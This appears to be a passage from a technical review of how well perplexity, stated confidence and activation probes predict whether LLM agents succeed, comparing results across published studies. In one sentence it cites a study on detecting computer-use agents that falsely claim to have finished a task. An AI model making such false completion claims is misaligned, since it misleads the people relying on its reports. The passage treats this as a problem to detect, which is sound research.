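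Mammen and colleagues did better still by reading the model's internal activations. One of their probes is a logistic regression trained on the average of the activations at the end of each action. Its AUROC averaged 0.76, and one of their two activation-based methods scored highest in all nine cases. The model's internal state seems to contain information about success that its word probabilities don't show.

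Training data limits all of these methods. The classifiers in *Last Step Matters* also learned from past runs and did not improve on verbal confidence, though they had only five inputs. A regression trained on one agent may not work for another, because higher mean perplexity is associated with failure in one of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 and with success in the other.

### Weighting votes by confidence

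Voting is a demanding test of a confidence score because it compares runs on the same question. *ParallelMuse* reports results for a plain majority vote over eight runs and for a vote that gives more weight to runs in which the model was more confident. The table converts the percentages into numbers of questions. A positive number means the weighted vote got more questions right than the plain vote.

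| Model | BrowseComp (200) | BrowseComp, Chinese (289) | GAIA (103) | Humanity's Last Exam (157) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −6 | −5 | −1 | +11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1 | −3 | +5 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | −1 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | +4 | −9 | +1 | +4 |

Li and colleagues say that, except on Humanity's Last Exam, weighting did worse for every model but Tongyi-DeepResearch. Their results don't fully support this. GPT-OSS-120B gained five questions on GAIA, DeepSeek tied on two benchmarks, and Tongyi-DeepResearch lost nine of the Chinese questions, the largest loss in the table. Two of the gaps on BrowseComp are a single question out of 200.

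Over all 16 comparisons, weighting gained a net 5 questions out of 2,996. It lost a total of 17 on the Chinese questions and gained 21 on Humanity's Last Exam. Li and colleagues suggest that confidence is more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam because that benchmark depends more on reasoning and less on web pages. *Last Step Matters* found the opposite for perplexity, which was worst at separating failures from successes on that benchmark for four of the five models. Both results can be true, since voting compares runs on the same question and *Last Step Matters* mixes questions. However, more than half of the gain in the voting data comes from one model.

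A weighted vote can also fail to show that a confidence score is useful. If six runs agree on a wrong answer and two agree on the right one, each correct run needs more than three times the weight of a wrong one to change the result. Small differences in confidence would rarely give the correct runs that much weight, even if they always had higher confidence.

### Why calibrated steps don't add up

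Even if each step's perplexity could be converted into a perfectly calibrated chance that the step succeeds, multiplying those chances wouldn't give the chance that the run succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with an example of two steps decided by one coin.

The missing quantity is the correlation between steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then:

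P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The coin example covers the two extremes, with ρ = 1 when both steps need heads and ρ = −1 when one needs heads and the other tails. In a milder case, two steps each succeed 90% of the time. The run then succeeds 81% of the time if ρ = 0 and 85.5% if ρ = 0.5. The step estimates are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those estimates can be right for both.

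For longer runs, the exact chance of success is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier steps succeeded. In the first version of the coin example, that chance is 50% for step 1 and 100% for step 2, so the formula correctly gives 50%. But step-level calibration doesn't provide these conditional chances, and they are hard to estimate late in a run because few runs get that far without a mistake.

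In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Lin and colleagues found that each step's outcome was positively correlated with the success of earlier steps for both models they tested. Multiplying the separate success rates therefore underestimated the agents' reliability beyond the first few steps. In a simpler experiment with chains of questions, only one of four conditions showed a correlation, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

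Even the exact formula leaves out retries. If a search works half the time and the agent can try it three times, it finds the page 87.5% of the time, while multiplying the three 50% chances gives 12.5%.

Lin and colleagues consider a definition that removes the paradox, in which a step is successful if the run can still succeed afterward. In the heads-and-tails version, step 1 then always fails because the run cannot succeed whichever way the coin lands, so an estimate of 50% for that step is no longer calibrated. But applying this definition requires deciding whether a run can still succeed, which is the problem the step scores were supposed to solve. When enough finished runs are available, it is simpler to calibrate a score directly against their outcomes, separately for each point in the run.

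### What could reconcile the results

Last-step perplexity averaged 0.67 for research agents, while last-action perplexity averaged 0.50 for agents using tools for a user. The content of the last step probably explains much of this gap. A research agent ends by working out its answer, so doubt about the answer can show up in the probabilities. A customer-service agent may issue a wrong refund at step 4 and then end with a polite closing message, which is easy to predict whether or not the refund was right.

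The two studies also score different tokens. Li and colleagues score everything the model writes in a step, while Bouchard and Chauhan score only the action. Neither study scores reasoning and tool calls separately on the same runs, so the effect of token choice can't be separated from the effect of the task. Where perplexity works best may also depend on the kind of mistake. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) used a second model to audit an agent and found that scoring the tokens of the agent's call worked best when errors were likely to be in the arguments. Asking the second model for a one-word verdict worked better for judging whether the work as a whole was right. On a set of BFCL tasks, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the token score.

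Studies also differ in what they predict. Grotov and Malykh used Holistic Trajectory Calibration to predict whether a coding agent's next call would produce an error, and it scored 0.82 to 0.85, well above its results for whole tasks. *CURA* (2026) tried to detect when an agent operating a computer falsely claimed to have finished. The best measure based on token probabilities scored 0.69, and several signals based only on the agent's behavior scored higher.

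Early uncertainty can help predict failure when a model keeps to its first approach. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, studied models reasoning without tools on mathematics, science and programming problems. They compared a classifier trained on token uncertainty in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens with one that used the whole text. In some combinations of model and problem set, the early tokens predicted failure better, which the researchers interpret as the model committing to a wrong approach early. In others, the whole text predicted failure better because uncertainty kept building. Their explanation of these two patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations.

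This is roughly what we would expect from path switching. When a model commits to an approach early, the evidence of whether it will fail also appears early, which isn't true of a research agent that changes direction eight times. However, Thoria and colleagues picked the best of six opening lengths using the same data, which made it more likely that one would beat the full text. They also had only one answer per question, so the opening may have shown only which questions were hard.

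That last problem affects nearly all the AUROCs here. Suppose an agent fails half of a set of tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A score that is higher for the hard tasks, but the same for every run on a given task, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all runs and is useless for choosing between two runs on the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on SWE-Bench Verified from properties of the task alone.

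*Last Step Matters* contains a similar case. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also computed semantic entropy from how often each answer appeared in the eight runs on a question. Semantic entropy gives all eight runs the same score, yet its AUROC averaged 0.82, against 0.75 for last-step perplexity on the same models and benchmarks. Some of perplexity's 0.67 could likewise come from its being higher on hard questions, which would help an operator decide which questions to give to a stronger model but not which run to stop. The existing data could be used to check this by comparing perplexity only between the eight runs on each question.

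## Whether perplexity measures the agent's own confidence

In *ParallelMuse*, Li and colleagues interpret falling perplexity as a sign that the agent is making "increasingly confident decisions and actions". That depends on what confidence means. An agent's "self-uncertainty" could be any of three things:

- the spread of probability over the tokens the model could write next, which entropy and perplexity measure
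- an estimate, somewhere in the model's internal activations, of whether its answer or action is right
- the confidence the model states when someone asks for it

Perplexity and the agent's confidence in its answer can differ. Consider two invented cases in which the agent looking for the headmaster is about to answer. In the first, it has found Bartels and is equally likely to begin with "Francis", "F." or "Bartels". In the second, it gives a probability of 0.99 to a wrong name that it copies from a page it has just read.

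| Measure | Right name, three ways to begin it | Wrong name, copied from a page |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the first token | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| Chance of being right, estimated from activations | 90% | 40% |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% |

Perplexity ranks the two answers the wrong way round, and stated confidence doesn't distinguish them.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of their output separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence did. In *Last Step Matters*, by contrast, verbal confidence beat perplexity for all five agents, the smallest of which has 27 billion parameters. Model size may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed.

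### What the questions ask

Verbal confidence is text the model writes, so it depends on training and the wording of the request as well as on the model's knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a measure called P(True) that avoids asking for a number. The model answers a question. The software then shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "True".

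Like perplexity, P(True) comes from token probabilities, but it is the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's wording. In the first invented case, each way of beginning the name has a probability of one third, while P(True) could be 90% for all of them. The method has some bias, because models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible. Showing a model several of its other attempts first could significantly improve its judgment.

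P(True) concerns whether an answer is correct, which is a fact about the world. Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(IK), short for "I know", which concerns the model itself. They trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions contained some self-knowledge. But as the researchers acknowledge, a model could also predict its own success well by learning which questions are hard for everyone.

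The main prompt in *Last Step Matters* has the agent rate how useful a step is, not whether the task will succeed. Li and colleagues told the agent to give a lower rating if the query was vague, relied on an unverified guess, or resembled searches that had already failed. Verbal confidence may outperform perplexity partly because this checklist makes the agent review its run.

The wording also complicates their finding that agents were overconfident. Halfway through the runs, average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. An agent could be right that 77% of its searches will find something relevant and still fail most of its tasks. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that ask about the final answer, using one model on two benchmarks. Those ratings predicted success poorly early in the run and much better at the end, so the wording probably doesn't explain why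 early predictions fail.

### Internal estimates of being right

A model's stated confidence might be just a readout of its token probabilities. If so, the model could not use it to detect a mistake after choosing an answer, because the same signal would determine both the answer and the confidence. Alternatively, the model might evaluate its answer separately.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence of an evaluation separate from token probabilities. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, without written reasoning. They examined the model's activations at the line break just after its answer, before the request for a confidence rating. Replacing these activations with ones from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Adding a confidence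 signal at the line break also changed the rating, while adding it just before the answer did not. The activations explained substantial variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their own confidence. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to decline. The probability of the chosen answer and the stated confidence, both measured in the first round, each helped predict when a model would decline in the second. Stated confidence helped even though it was worse than the probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal estimate.

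They also changed this estimate in Gemma 3 27B. Adding activations associated with high confidence made the model decline less often, and adding the opposite made it decline more often. They found these activations by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where it preferred answering only slightly. The intervention may therefore have acted partly on the model's tendency to decline, as well as on its estimate of being right.

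These experiments suggest that an internal estimate exists, at least for short factual answers, and that token probabilities capture only part of it. The second study's setup was also unusually favorable to token probabilities, because each answer was a single digit that the model could write in only one way.

### Predicting wrong tool calls from activations

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, looked for a similar signal in tool calls. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a call matches the correct one, using final-layer activations at the function's name, its arguments and the closing bracket.

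| Model | Calls that were wrong | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of assuming every call is right | Wrong calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% |

For Qwen, assuming that every call was right would have been more accurate than using the classifier, and only 34% of the calls the classifier flagged were wrong. The results for GPT-OSS and Llama also cover all 2,411 calls. Healy and colleagues set aside only a fifth of the calls for testing, so these results may include calls from the training data.

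Running the agent three times and checking whether its calls agreed was 93.5% to 95% accurate, but required extra computation. For Llama, the figures for this method imply that about 24% of calls were wrong, not 43%, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same calls. The study doesn't compare the classifier with perplexity.

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) compares activations with token probabilities. Its method, MICE, decodes a rough version of the tool call from each intermediate layer of the model and measures how closely it resembles the final call. A call that took shape gradually may be more trustworthy than one that changed in the last few layers. MICE combines these similarities with the joint probability of the call's tokens, excluding fixed formatting. It learns from 1,500 past calls to predict whether a new one is correct.

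The token probability was badly calibrated when used directly as a chance of success, with errors of 0.184 to 0.312 for three Llama models. The better version of MICE reduced the errors to between 0.032 and 0.041. But just adjusting the token probability to match past success rates reduced them to between 0.036 and 0.050, so most of the improvement didn't require the model's activations.

The activations helped more when the agent had to decide whether to make a call. Suppose a correct call earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and making no call earns 0. If the chance of being correct is p, a call is worthwhile only when p − 9(1 − p) is positive, which means p must exceed 0.9. An agent that relied on the unadjusted probability lost an average of 0.32 to 1.53 points per request. With the adjusted probability it broke even, and with MICE it gained 0.01 to 0.02 points. When a wrong call lost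 only 1 point, MICE earned about 0.06 to 0.07 points more than the adjusted probability.

Token probability was still the most important input to MICE, and for Llama 3 8B it was two to three times as important as any layer similarity. Activations therefore add information that token probabilities lack, as Mammen and colleagues also found for whole tasks, but they don't make token probabilities redundant.

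### Lower entropy on a model's own text

After their initial training on large amounts of text, most models go through post-training, which teaches them to act as assistants. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, May 2026) found that post-trained models have lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing text from elsewhere.

G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy while it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Overall, they report that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap before post-training.

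Part of the explanation seems to be that reading a surprising token makes a model less certain about what comes next. If H is the entropy before a token and S is the token's surprisal, the change in entropy roughly followed:

change in H / H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The constant a was similar across the conditions tested. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy tended to fall even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing the model's activations toward those associated with high surprisal also raised the entropy of its output, which suggests that surprisal is one cause of changes in entropy.

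This makes it harder to interpret a change in entropy after a tool response. An agent's reasoning before a search mostly continues its own words, but its first words after the response may follow thousands of tokens that someone else wrote. Its entropy could rise because the page's text is unfamiliar, even if the page answers the question. Dong and colleagues explained the rises they saw after tool responses in a similar way. Comparing entropy after a helpful page with entropy after an unhelpful one of similar length and surprisal would be fairer than comparing entropy before and after a page.

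The same effect could distort deferral to a larger model. If the larger model takes over for a few steps and its text stays in the context, the small model's perplexity may rise when it resumes, which could trigger more deferrals. Perplexity may also fall over a run partly because the context fills up with the agent's own predictable words, even if its decisions are no better founded. These are predictions from the chat experiments. G. and Lindsey didn't test agents that alternate between their own text and tool responses.

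Entropy and explicit reports diverged here too. Llama-3.1-70B could often report whether someone else had inserted the beginning of its answer. G. and Lindsey could reverse this report by changing the information the model had stored about the user's request. The part of the change related to entropy and surprisal had no effect on the report, while the rest reproduced the full effect. The ability to report who wrote a passage therefore seems to depend on a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy.

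### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

If perplexity measured an agent's confidence in its picture of the situation, it should fall as that picture becomes clearer. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied the relationship between beliefs and actions by having gpt-oss-20b move through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent saw the whole grid at every step. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

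The researchers trained classifiers on the model's activations to estimate where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The resulting probabilities are its decoded belief. They also used the agent's moves to infer how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move the agent made

Both expectations use the decoded belief, so the gap is zero when the agent makes the move that its apparent beliefs and values favor.

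| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Entropy of decoded belief, all decisions | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Belief-action gap, states new to the classifiers | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Entropy of decoded belief, states new to the classifiers | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, but those beliefs were less precise.

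These figures depend on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale. The rise in entropy could just mean that the agent's location was harder to read from the activations they chose. The grid was still in the context, so the model could look up its location there.

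The probabilities of the moves provide more direct evidence. In 95 of the runs, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and measured the probability of each direction. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. For a one-token action, these probabilities correspond to perplexities of 2.86 and 1.09.

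This growing certainty had little to do with corrected beliefs about the grid. The model answered 82.8% of the researchers' questions about the grid correctly before its preferred move had settled and 83.0% afterward. Its preferred move changed 682 times in this part of the study, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers about the current grid becoming right or wrong. In three decisions from a small set chosen mostly for failures, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked, although the agent had moved that way.

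Even when the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, adding one sentence in favor of the second most likely move changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases across all levels of probability. Low perplexity on an action therefore means that the text so far strongly favors it. The agent may still lack good grounds for the action, and may switch if the text suggests something else.

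### What an outside reader can recover

Reasoning can make stated confidence much more informative. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and to 0.85 with about 3,400. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so better answers don't fully explain the improvement.

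Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty and forms one by writing out the alternatives. As evidence, they had GPT-4o-mini predict DeepSeek's answer from the reasoning alone. The entropy of this prediction had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting DeepSeek's mistakes, almost the same as that of DeepSeek's stated confidence.

Their conclusion is too strong. DeepSeek was prompted to discuss its confidence while reasoning, so the outside reader could sometimes see it working out the rating. The two scores were equally good at finding mistakes overall, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also found an internal estimate in a model that hadn't written any reasoning.

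Perplexity takes little compute, and it has other advantages over asking the agent. It applies to the action the agent takes, whereas a separate question can bring out information that the agent ignored when it acted, as with the blocked moves. Perplexity also avoids verbal habits such as stating 95% for every answer, although training does affect it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback had poorly calibrated token probabilities, but a simple temperature adjustment fixed much of this.

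Perplexity can be useful without revealing something only the agent knows. The outside monitor in *Last Step Matters* and the small model that Grotov and Malykh used both gave useful warnings without the agent's own probabilities. Any capable reader may be able to detect much of the useful signal, in which case perplexity would partly measure how difficult or unusual the situation is rather than the agent's private doubt. However, an outside reader has to process the run again.
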